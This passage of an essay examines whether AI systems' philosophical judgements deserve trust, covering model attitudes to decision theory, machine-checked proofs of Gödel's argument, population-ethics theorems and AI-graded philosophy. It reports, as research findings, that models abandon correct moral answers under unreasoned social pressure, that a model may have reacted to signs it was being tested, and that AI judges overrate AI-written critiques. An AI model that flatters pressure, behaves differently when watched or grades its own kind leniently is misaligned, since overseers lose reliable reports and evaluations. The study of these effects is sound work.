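| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% | 22% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, while the 2009 percentages include them. Specialists in 2009 also favoured two-boxing more strongly than philosophers in general did. In the departments that both surveys covered, two-boxing seems to have become more popular among specialists by 2020, though this compares only 31 people with 22.

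Skilled models and skilled philosophers favour different answers, so skill can't be leading both groups to the right one. Something else must explain the trend in at least one group. Suppose someone starts with even odds and treats each trend as three times as likely if the answer it favours is right as if it is wrong. The trend among models would raise her confidence in one-boxing from 50% to 75%, and the trend among philosophers would bring it back to 50%.

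The capability questions can't show that the models are better at decision theory than decision theorists are, which would give her a way to break the tie. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos had already come close to the top score on these questions. Decision theorists would presumably do well too, since they wrote much of the literature that explains what the theories recommend. In Goldman's terms, both groups are experts in the weak sense, and that doesn't settle which of them is right about the boxes.

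The survey can't show why specialists favour two boxes. Years of thinking about the objections may have convinced them. A field can also pass its opinions on to its students. Or people who already find causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to enter the field. That kind of selection seems likely in the philosophy of religion, where many specialists were probably religious before they chose the subject. Of 25 such specialists, 44% thought that being the same person over time depends on some further fact beyond body and psychology, against 13% of philosophers in comparable departments.

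*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows how hard it is for an outsider to judge experts. Its author calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem, but thinks they do great on whether a person could survive as a digital copy of their brain, where few of them share the common view that this would be death. The author is judging the experts by whether they share the author's views, as we would expect from McGrath's argument about moral advisers.

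### What else could move the models

A third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), makes the results harder to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in 2017. An agent following FDT treats its choice as the output of a procedure and picks the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure affects events, including in the predictor's forecast. Like EDT, FDT recommends one-boxing. Since the data set measures only agreement with EDT and CDT, a model that followed FDT would look much like one that followed EDT.

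The theories recommend different actions in a case called XOR blackmail. Suppose a company may have a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the company a letter demanding $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Paying can't prevent a scandal.

EDT recommends paying, because a company that gets the letter and pays can infer that it has no scandal. CDT recommends refusing, because paying would not improve anything. FDT also recommends refusing, but because it compares policies. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, a company with a policy of paying loses $100 million in the 99% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.5 million on average. A company with a policy of refusing loses $1.5 million on average.

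When Claude Mythos 5 answered the attitude questions at the highest effort setting, it mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts. Anthropic examined 102 in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them the model concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT recommended CDT's answer instead, and it followed FDT in 10. So FDT describes this model's choices better than EDT does. However, Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends in each case, so these figures rely on the model's own reading of the theory. The model could have settled on an answer first and then interpreted FDT to fit it.

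The results for the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, are different. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a contributor to the data set reported 17 questions on which that model did not consistently give EDT's answer, excluding 16 that are poor measures of attitude. EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's disagreement with EDT on those. One of the 16 excluded questions is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that the program will produce an agent that acts as CDT recommends. A "no" counts towards CDT, though someone could answer "no" because the programmer never asked for an EDT agent.

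Whichever theory the models follow, they may have picked it up from their training text. Mythos 5's transcript on XOR blackmail gives some evidence of this. The model identified the case as coming from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and wrote that the expected answer was no. Its training data included public internet text, and supporters of FDT have written a great deal online. A larger model might remember more of this writing, and a model given more time on a problem might recall more of it. If so, capability and one-boxing would rise together even if one-boxing were wrong. Anthropic also notes that the model may have been responding to signs that it was being tested.

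Researchers could check this explanation by training two otherwise similar models, one without any text about Newcomb's problem or FDT. They could then teach both models what the theories say and ask them the attitude questions. If the trend towards one-boxing still appeared in the model that was never trained on arguments for it, memory would be a much less plausible explanation. The result still wouldn't show that one-boxing is right, since people on both sides can reason well from their own starting points.

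Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, is a less likely source of the trend. Anthropic mentions an argument that such training should push models towards CDT, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward, but the trend goes the other way. Other parts of post-training, such as examples of how a developer wants its assistant to reason, could still contribute to the trend.

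### Playing against a near-copy

In *Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Jack Spencer suggests that realistic Newcomb problems might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are nearly copies of each other, each player's choice is evidence of what the other will do but doesn't cause the other's choice. CDT recommends defecting in this case, just as it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

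In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models this game with and without a score for how similar the two players were. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the reasons they gave concerned their own payoff. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, much as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80% similarity, but less often as similarity rose further.

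Whether a given score favours cooperation depends on what one thinks a player does when it doesn't follow the other's lead. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing (these payoffs are only an illustration). With a score of 60%, the two readings that Kundu and colleagues found in the models' reasoning give opposite advice:

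| What the other player does the remaining 40% of the time | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Defects regardless | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Does the opposite of one's own choice | $1.80 | $2.60 |

So two models could both reason as EDT recommends and still act differently. The first reading was the more common one.

Some models also responded to things that should hardly matter. Telling them how different the players were, rather than how similar, made some cooperate much less. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were just random noise. A careful evidential reasoner would want to know where a score came from before treating it as evidence about the other player.

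Kundu and colleagues think evidential reasoning suits AI agents much better than it suits people, since two agents may run the same model. People seldom meet a near copy of themselves, which might explain why AIs and human specialists differ without either group reasoning badly. But a causal decision theorist would still recommend defecting against an exact copy, so the dispute would remain. And GPT 5.4 mini's behaviour suggests that the possibility of meeting a copy isn't enough to make models agree.

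### Factual skill and moral pressure

Decision theory is a small field, and skill might carry over better in other fields. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared how models respond to social pressure on factual and moral questions. They tested whether models change their answers more readily when someone pushes them towards the truth than when someone pushes them away from it, as an adviser should.

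They took factual questions from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, and moral questions from a third, ETHICS, which covers commonsense morality, duties, justice and virtues. Every question had two possible answers. After recording a model's answer, they asked again, adding a one-sentence claim, with no reason given, that experts or most people favoured one of the two. Nine models produced 972,000 responses under this pressure. The averages below are for the strongest wording.

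| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the key before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers that a model gave up under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers that a model corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, helpful pressure changed more answers than misleading pressure, and models with higher factual scores yielded less to misleading pressure (a correlation of −0.78). On moral questions, the direction of the pressure made almost no difference, and factual skill did not predict how much a model yielded (a correlation of 0.03). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" in moral judgement and that greater capability alone is unlikely to fix this.

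The first moral result is weaker than it looks, because the models' moral answers matched the key about as often as coin tosses would. If a model picked its moral answers at random and changed 37% of them when contradicted, about half its original answers would match the key. It would give up 37% of those under misleading pressure and correct 37% of the others under helpful pressure, which is almost exactly what the table shows. Any model whose answers are unrelated to the key will seem direction-blind, whether or not it can tell good moral advice from bad.

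Kim and Flanigan checked whether uncertainty explained the difference by looking only at answers that models gave with high confidence. Misleading pressure still overturned 41.2% of the moral answers, compared with 19.3% of the factual ones. But a model can be confident in answers that have no relation to the answer key. GPT-4o matched the key on only 48.6% of the moral questions, which is odd because some of them are about commonsense morality. The low score may mean that something went wrong in turning the material into two-choice questions.

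Chance-level scores don't by themselves imply the finding about factual skill, since better models could still have held on to their moral answers more firmly. But the finding depends heavily on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. Under misleading pressure, it gave up only 11.5% of its right moral answers, fewer than GPT-4o did, although it was the worst at factual questions. When it had to write out brief reasoning first, it gave up 90.7%, so its earlier resistance probably wasn't a sign of good judgement. The published figures for the other eight models give a correlation of about −0.6. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, but the correlation makes it hard to conclude that factual skill has no bearing on moral resistance. The models, which include GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, are also old and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

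The results for models that reasoned before answering may be more useful. With brief reasoning, models gave up 50.7% of their right moral answers under misleading pressure, up from 37.1%. The share of wrong moral answers they corrected rose by about as much. Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 samples of reasoning from cases in which a model gave in to misleading pressure. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so the model never reached the answer in the key, even as an intermediate step. Telling models to judge independently of what others think cut both kinds of change by more than half, but did not make them better at distinguishing helpful from misleading pressure.

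Anthropic's models agreed with EDT more when they reasoned for longer, but this trend may not be evidence that EDT is right. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, reasoning increased the influence of a bare claim that experts or most people favoured an answer. If a model recalls that the people who wrote about a case favoured one answer, longer reasoning could likewise increase the influence of that memory.

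## Gödel's ontological argument: checking the steps and choosing the premises

A proof checker accepts a step only if a fixed rule allows it, so claims about what experts or most people think don't affect the result. It tests whether an argument is *valid*, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Few philosophical arguments have been tested this way as much as the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

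### The argument

Ontological arguments try to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles, without any observation. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one, and argued that such a being would be greater if it existed in reality. Leibniz objected that Anselm had only assumed that such a being is possible. Gödel wanted to prove the possibility too. In 1970 he showed a sketch of his argument to the logician Dana Scott. According to *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025), Scott then presented a slightly altered version in a seminar.

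The argument is about "positive" properties, a term that Gödel left undefined, though he remarked that he meant it in a moral and aesthetic sense. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, set out Scott's version with three definitions:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties.
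- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

The version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

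The derivation first shows that a God-like being is possible. Suppose some positive property were impossible, meaning that nothing could have it. It would then imply every property, including its own negation, because there could be no counterexample. Axiom 2 would make that negation positive as well, which axiom 1 forbids. So every positive property is possible. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.

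The next step is that being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose such a being is wise. Wisdom must then be positive, since otherwise the lack of wisdom would be positive and the being would lack wisdom. By axiom 4, wisdom is positive in every possible world (every complete way things could have been), so anything God-like, in any world, is wise. The same reasoning applies to every other property the being has.

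A God-like being has every positive property, including necessary existence, and being God-like is one of its essences. So if a God-like being exists, one exists necessarily.

The last step assumes that if world V is possible from the standpoint of world W, then W is possible from the standpoint of V. Some world that is possible from ours contains a God-like being. In that world such a being exists necessarily, so every world possible from there contains one, and by the assumption ours is one of those worlds. The same reasoning works from any starting world, so a God-like being exists necessarily.

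### What the software found

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version of the argument into a form that theorem provers can handle, and reported the results in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence*. The provers LEO-II and Satallax confirmed every step, although neither could get from the axioms to the conclusion without the intermediate theorems. Nitpick, a program that searches for small models, found one in which all the axioms are true, so they don't contradict each other.

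Philosophers had criticized Gödel for relying on S5, a strong logic of possibility and necessity. The automated proof requires only a weaker assumption: if world A is possible relative to world B, then B is possible relative to A. Without that assumption, Nitpick found a counterexample. The objection to S5 therefore fails, but the argument depends on this assumption as a sixth premise, in addition to the five listed axioms.

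The axioms and definitions in Gödel's own manuscript are inconsistent. His definition of essence doesn't require a thing to have its essences. Nothing could be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself implies every other property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A thing then has necessary existence only if something must be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But Gödel's axioms also imply that necessary existence is positive and that, for each positive property, something could have it.

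LEO-II found this contradiction in 2013, more than forty years after Gödel wrote the manuscript. Its refutation was hard to read, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that understanding and verifying it took a lot of time. When Timothy Chow called the flaw a "minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmüller (2022) replied in *Odifreddi* that as far as he knew nobody had noticed it before. Both points seem fair, since Scott had already added the missing requirement because it seemed natural to him, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Some of Gödel's earlier notes include it too.

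The provers also confirmed the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's result that the axioms lead to modal collapse, meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. Being God-like necessarily implies all of that being's properties, including this one. Since every possible world contains a God-like being, it is raining in Vienna in all of them. The same reasoning applies to every truth, so nothing could have been otherwise, which some philosophers read as an argument against free will. Most critics see modal collapse as a reason to reject an axiom, but Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted the result.

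### Adding up the doubts

None of this shows that the axioms are true. The model that Nitpick found has one possible world containing one thing, which could be a pebble. If "positive" meant "had by the pebble", all five axioms would be true and the pebble would be God-like. Benzmüller and Scott also rewrote the assumptions for negative properties, and the software proved that a being with every negative property necessarily exists. A prover uses only the logical form of the axioms, so it can't show whether they describe goodness.

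How confident a valid argument should make someone depends on how much they doubt its premises. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, so

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + P(premise 2 false) + … + P(last premise false).

If an argument has ten premises, each 95% likely, the doubts add up to 10 × 5% = 50%, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Scott's version has six premises, counting the assumption about possibility.

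| Confidence in each premise | Guaranteed by six premises | All six true, if independent | Guaranteed by ten premises | All ten true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 0% | 35% |
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 11% |

These figures are minimums, since a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it has a false premise.

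A reader can add her doubt about whether the steps are valid to her doubts about the premises. Suppose she thinks each of Scott's six premises is 95% likely and that there is a 10% chance of a mistake in the derivation. The conclusion must then be at least 60% likely for her before the machine check, and at least 70% likely after it. If she thinks each premise is only 80% likely, the argument sets no minimum above zero, with or without the check.

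The bound also applies to people who reject the conclusion. If an atheist is 95% sure that there is no God-like being, his doubts about the six premises must add up to at least 95%. He therefore can't find every premise almost certain, and must give at least one of them about a 16% chance of being false. The requirement is stricter for Gödel's original manuscript, because axioms 1, 2 and 5 contradict each other under its definition of essence. Anyone who keeps that definition must have doubts about the three axioms that add up to at least 100%, so they can't be more than 67% confident in every one of them.

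Having fewer premises is not enough reason to prefer an argument. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, discusses a version that reaches the conclusion from two axioms, without assuming that possibility between worlds is symmetric. The first axiom says that any conjunction of positive properties is positive, which makes being God-like positive. The second combines several conditions, including that if everything with a positive property also has some other property, even if only by coincidence, that other property is positive too, and that a property nothing has is never positive. These two conditions already imply that every positive property belongs to something that exists, which is very close to what the argument was supposed to prove. Someone who was 95% sure of each of Scott's axioms might reasonably be much less sure of this second axiom. In *Exploring Simplified Variants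 of Gödel's Ontological Argument in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), Benzmüller leaves it to philosophers and theologians to judge whether such simplifications make the argument more persuasive.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Some proofs in population ethics end in a contradiction, so the probabilities we assign to each of their premises being false must add up to at least 100%. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has produced several. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he proves that any theory that ranks populations only by people's well-being and meets three reasonable conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average well-being.

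A later theorem, in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003), shows that no theory can meet five conditions. Put roughly, they are:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is the better one.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living makes a population better.
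- **General non-extreme priority.** Making one person slightly worse off does not make things worse overall if it raises enough other people from lives barely worth living to very good lives.
- **Non-elitism.** Making one better-off person slightly worse off does not make things worse overall if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- **Avoiding the very repugnant conclusion.** It is not true that, for every population of people with very good lives and any number of people in torment, some population made up of those tormented people and many others with lives barely worth living would be better.

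In outline, the proof builds a chain of populations, starting with a million people who have very good lives. It makes their lives slightly better and adds a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which is an improvement by dominance addition. It then lowers the well-being of a thousand of the added people in small steps until they are in torment, at each step raising enough of the other added people to very good lives. By general non-extreme priority, no step makes things worse. Finally, it lowers the very good lives in small steps, each time raising many of the people who are still worse off, which non-elitism allows. The resulting population has a thousand people in torment and a vast number whose lives are barely worth living, and it is better than the original million. The full proof takes more care and also uses egalitarian dominance.

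Anyone who accepts the background assumptions, such as that "better than" is transitive, must be at most 80% confident in at least one of the five conditions. But, as with the mere addition paradox, the proof doesn't show which condition to doubt. A totalist gives up the last condition, because enough barely good lives will outweigh any amount of torment in the total. A critical-level theorist gives up dominance addition, because the added lives may fall below the critical level. Both can accept every line of the proof and still disagree as much as before. In *Population ethics*, Arrhenius (2009) describes the options as rejecting a deeply held intuition, accepting moral scepticism, or rethinking how people justify moral claims.

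Stronger theorems make it harder to justify rejecting a condition. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) derives a contradiction from conditions that are logically weaker and more intuitively compelling than earlier ones, so critics have less to object to.

### How formal work can narrow a dispute

Proofs can advance philosophical disputes. For example, the chain of populations depends on a premise, not listed among the five conditions, that a finite number of slight decreases in well-being can take someone from a very good life to a terrible one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* calls this premise Finite Fine-Grainedness and describes it as dubious. Some theorists deny it because they think some levels of well-being are so much better than others that no finite series of slight losses connects them. Their theories can meet all of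 Arrhenius's conditions. The paper then proves amended theorems for choices with uncertain outcomes, which include every real choice that affects who will exist. So philosophers have found a way to avoid Arrhenius's result that isn't apparent from his list of conditions, and a reason to think it won't help much in practice.

Written proofs can also contain mistakes. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter versions of the proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, the one Arrhenius favours. Machine checking can catch problems of this kind.

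Gregor Damschen splits axiom 1 of Scott's version, the second axiom in Gödel's manuscript, into two claims: at least one of a property and its negation is positive, and at most one is. The provers showed that proving a God-like being possible uses only "at most one", while proving that being God-like is an essence also needs "at least one". Someone might reasonably think that neither being left-handed nor not being left-handed is positive. That person can accept that a God-like being is possible and reject the step about essences.

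Formal work has also narrowed the argument about modal collapse. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Gomes claimed in 2026 that the collapse is built into any argument that treats positive properties as an ultrafilter (roughly, a consistent collection that contains exactly one of each property and its negation) generated by God. Benzmüller refuted this with a model with two possible worlds and one being that exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are those the being has there. Suppose it rains in only one of the worlds. The property of being such that it rains is then positive in that world but not in the other. A God-like being exists in both worlds, but the rain is not necessary, so there is no modal collapse.

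The model violates axiom 4, that positive properties are necessarily positive. Benzmüller also proved that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, axiom 4 holds exactly when everything true is necessarily true. So within this family of theories, avoiding the collapse requires giving up axiom 4. More extensive changes to the argument can also avoid it. Robert Koons suggested restricting what counts as a property, and "being such that it is raining in Vienna" is a natural candidate for exclusion. C. Anthony Anderson redefined a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. Melvin Fitting changed what "positive" applies to. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor (2019), in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse*, found that Anderson's and Fitting's versions are closely related, although they look different.

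This is progress, and AI could speed it up a great deal. People can now argue about axiom 4, or about what counts as a property, instead of about the whole proof. But they still have to decide what to believe about those premises, and a proof that assumes the premises can't help them do that.

### AI as a translator of arguments

In July 2026, Benzmüller gave a talk in Berlin about questions that he and Scott had left open, and suggested that current AI systems might help settle them. One was whether the final step of Gödel's argument works in S4, a modal logic in which one world can be possible relative to another without the reverse being true. Proofs answering the S4 questions followed within a day. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) explains why he didn't circulate them.

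Isabelle has no built-in modal logic, so he uses a richer logic that it does have to represent a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. The richer logic has terms for individual worlds, which the language of Gödel's argument lacks. A proof that uses such terms is correct in the richer logic but may not be a proof in the logic of the original argument. The early proofs appeared to use such terms.

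With help from Anthropic's Claude, Benzmüller developed a program that searches proofs for these terms. It cleared 313 of the 427 results from his work with Scott. The other 114 proofs contained terms that automated provers had introduced, but each of those results has another proof that passes. Benzmüller conjectured that a certain kind of formula could not both pass the program's check and do harm. Björn Lindheim, using a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, produced a proof in which such a formula did both, and Benzmüller then tightened the test. The agents also answered several of Benzmüller's remaining questions within days.

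The answer to the open questions turned out to be yes, but at first for an unconvincing reason. Gödel noted that a conjunction of any number of positive properties is positive, and the proofs applied this to a conjunction of no properties. Benzmüller thinks this makes the axiom too strong. He restricted it to two or more different properties and proved the results again, though in one version he also had to change another clause to keep a God-like being possible. The software could work out what follows from each reading of "any number", but a person had to choose the reading.

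He checked his theorems in both Isabelle and Lean, so a bug in one system would go unnoticed only if the other had it too. A companion paper, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), translates the earlier work into Lean and records which postulates each result uses. Using two systems protects against faulty proofs, but both can verify the same mistranslation of Gödel's argument.

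Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) covers its use in both mathematics and logical reasoning. A proof assistant will reject a translation with bad syntax, but it will accept one that means the wrong thing. For example, one of Gödel's axioms says that either a property or its negation is positive, but not both. He wrote it with a sign that logicians normally use for "or", which allows both. If a model translated the sign that way, a property and its negation could both be positive. The file would load without errors, but the proof that a God-like being is possible would fail.

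Researchers have several ways to look for such mistakes:

- They can compare a translation with one that an expert wrote and test whether the two are equivalent, which is the subject of *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026).
- They can reword the original statement and see whether the model's translation changes in meaning, as in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025).
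- They can diagnose and correct particular errors of meaning, which is the aim of *FormalRx* (2026).
- They can verify translations into logic with a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on another model's opinion, the approach of *FOL-Proof* (2026).

These tests suit mathematics better than philosophy. The test for equivalence needs a correct translation to compare with, and philosophers may disagree about which translation is correct. It would mark Scott's definition of essence as a mistranslation of the one in Gödel's manuscript because the two definitions aren't equivalent, even though Scott's makes the argument consistent. A model could also pass the rewording test by making the same mistake every time.

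The prompts in the rewording experiment instruct the model to "make reasonable assumptions" when a statement is underspecified. This is sensible for a mathematics problem, but in philosophy the assumption may be the point in dispute. Gödel's manuscript doesn't specify whether "positive" applies to a concept, such as being the tallest person in the room, or to the set of things that fall under it. In Scott's version it applies to concepts, and the argument implies that everything true is necessarily true. In Fitting's version it applies to sets, and that consequence doesn't follow. If a model chose one reading without saying so, its choice would settle whether the argument has its most disputed consequence before the prover started.

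A better approach for philosophy may be to ask for several translations and have the software check which results depend on the choice. Benzmüller and Scott did this for "exists", running the argument once with quantifiers that cover only the things in a given world and again with quantifiers that cover everything in any world. The main results were the same, so readers can judge the argument without first settling which reading Gödel meant.

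## Whether people can recognize a better argument than they could write

Most philosophical arguments are written in ordinary prose and never put through a proof checker. People have to judge the premises for themselves. If an AI becomes better at philosophy than people are, people will have to judge arguments they couldn't have written.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog has a plan, the "escalating ladder", that depends on people being able to recognize better arguments than they could write. Philosophers design tests and grade AIs on them, and developers modify the AIs to earn better grades, until some AIs are better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. Graders should reward skill in reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion, although a bad enough conclusion, such as that the Earth is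 flat, suggests a mistake in the reasoning.

The plan assumes that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to know that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that the general claim was not at all obvious. Bentham's Bulldog grants that graders might eventually stop being able to recognize work better than their own, but would find it a bit surprising if this happened abruptly.

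Even if the assumption holds, a small bias in grading could build up. Suppose half of the first generation of AIs lean towards totalism and half towards critical-level theories, and each AI's successors inherit its leaning. The graders try to be neutral, but a totalist AI is 10% more likely to pass than an equally skilled rival. The ratio of totalists to rivals grows by 10% with each round of grading. After 20 rounds it is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, so 87% of the AIs are totalists.

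| How much more likely the favoured side is to pass | Its share after 5 rungs | After 10 rungs | After 20 rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 87% |
| 25% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

Someone who looked only at the last generation might think the AIs had converged on the truth. The same arithmetic would help the plan if graders were slightly more likely to pass AIs that held the right view. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the ladder amplifies any steady preference, so the graders' ability to spot good arguments has to affect their grades more than their biases do.

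AI graders do have biases that could spread in this way. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers asked the model Qwen 3.6-27B to score critiques of arguments in philosophy and related subjects. Among the critiques that a human expert considered nearly worthless, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the 58 written by AIs, but to only 10% of the 42 written by people. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers had used other AI judges to select some of the AI-written critiques, which may have favoured critiques that such judges overrate.

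Training on the expert's ratings reduced both figures to zero, and most of the model's improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. So developers can correct a bias like this while people can still grade the work correctly, but they would have nothing to correct it with once the work is beyond any human grader.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Mathematics supports the ladder's assumption. A student can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes in a few minutes, though hardly any would have found it. The proof consists of small steps, and someone who has checked them all doesn't need to consider any other arguments on the subject.

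In chess, by contrast, checking that a move is the best one can't be much easier than finding the best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a player with a quick way to check a move could check all 35 and find the best one almost as quickly. For chess on boards of any size, the worst cases of both tasks take exponentially longer to solve as the board grows.

Many philosophical questions are like chess in this respect, because they have only a few possible answers. Newcomb's problem, for example, has two. Anyone who could reliably recognize the right answer to such a question could find it by considering each possible answer. The ladder's assumption is therefore more plausible for arguments than for answers, since there are too many possible arguments to try one by one.

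But judging an argument may also be like judging a chess move, which is good only if the player has a good answer to every reply. An argument is strong only if its defenders have a good reply to every objection, and a reply is good only if it survives every rejoinder. Rejecting arguments as too weak to build on when their only merit is that nobody has refuted them yet, as a critic of this comparison might, would rule out a lot of philosophy. For example, the case for totalism depends on how well totalists can explain away the repugnant conclusion, and philosophers have been adding replies and counter-replies since 1984.

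Wei Dai has written that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy. His example is the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers. The example assumes that two-boxing is wrong, but decision theorists are split on the problem, so if either answer is right, at least a fifth of them failed to recognize it, although they presumably knew the arguments well. Dai also worries that if a model did learn to do good philosophy, its developers might not know how to bring this ability out, for instance which philosophers to have it imitate.

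### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about which arguments for it are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, using 951 critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 for clarity, correctness, strength and other qualities, and gave it an overall score.

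One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything she believes is true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails, though it sounds right, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while the model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

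According to another critique, the moral claim comes in with the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1. Many readers who would not have thought of it can probably see that it is better, and the ladder works only if graders can do the same with much harder material.

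To measure agreement, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. On a measure that combines the scores, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. After seven or eight hours of discussion, the differences fell to 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was off by 0.17. The researchers came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion.

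This is the best evidence here for the ladder's first rung, but the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues say that other raters might have produced different results. One of the three large disagreements that remained was about how compelling an intuition was. The raters also found it hard to decide how many rejoinders to count. For example, one text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replies that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and this child would otherwise never have existed. That reply seems strong at first, but weaker to someone who knows the objections to the view behind it.

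Cooper and colleagues also report that models sometimes make a correct point "by accident" and then write something that shows they haven't understood it. A generous grader may read a good argument into a vague remark and credit the AI with it.

The collection has since grown to 1,461 critiques, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of them. It makes up 60% of an index of reasoning ability that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) present in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index measures skill at judging arguments by how closely a model's ratings match the human ones. Epoch AI, which also publishes the results, describes this part of the score as a correlation with the experts' average. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

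An AI that judged arguments better than Cooper does would therefore lose marks wherever the two disagreed, as we would expect from McGrath's argument about moral advisers. Developers can use the index to tell when an AI grades about as well as a careful human, which would justify using that AI on the ladder's second rung. But they can't use it to tell whether the graders on the third rung are better than a careful human.

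### Blind ratings of AI philosophy

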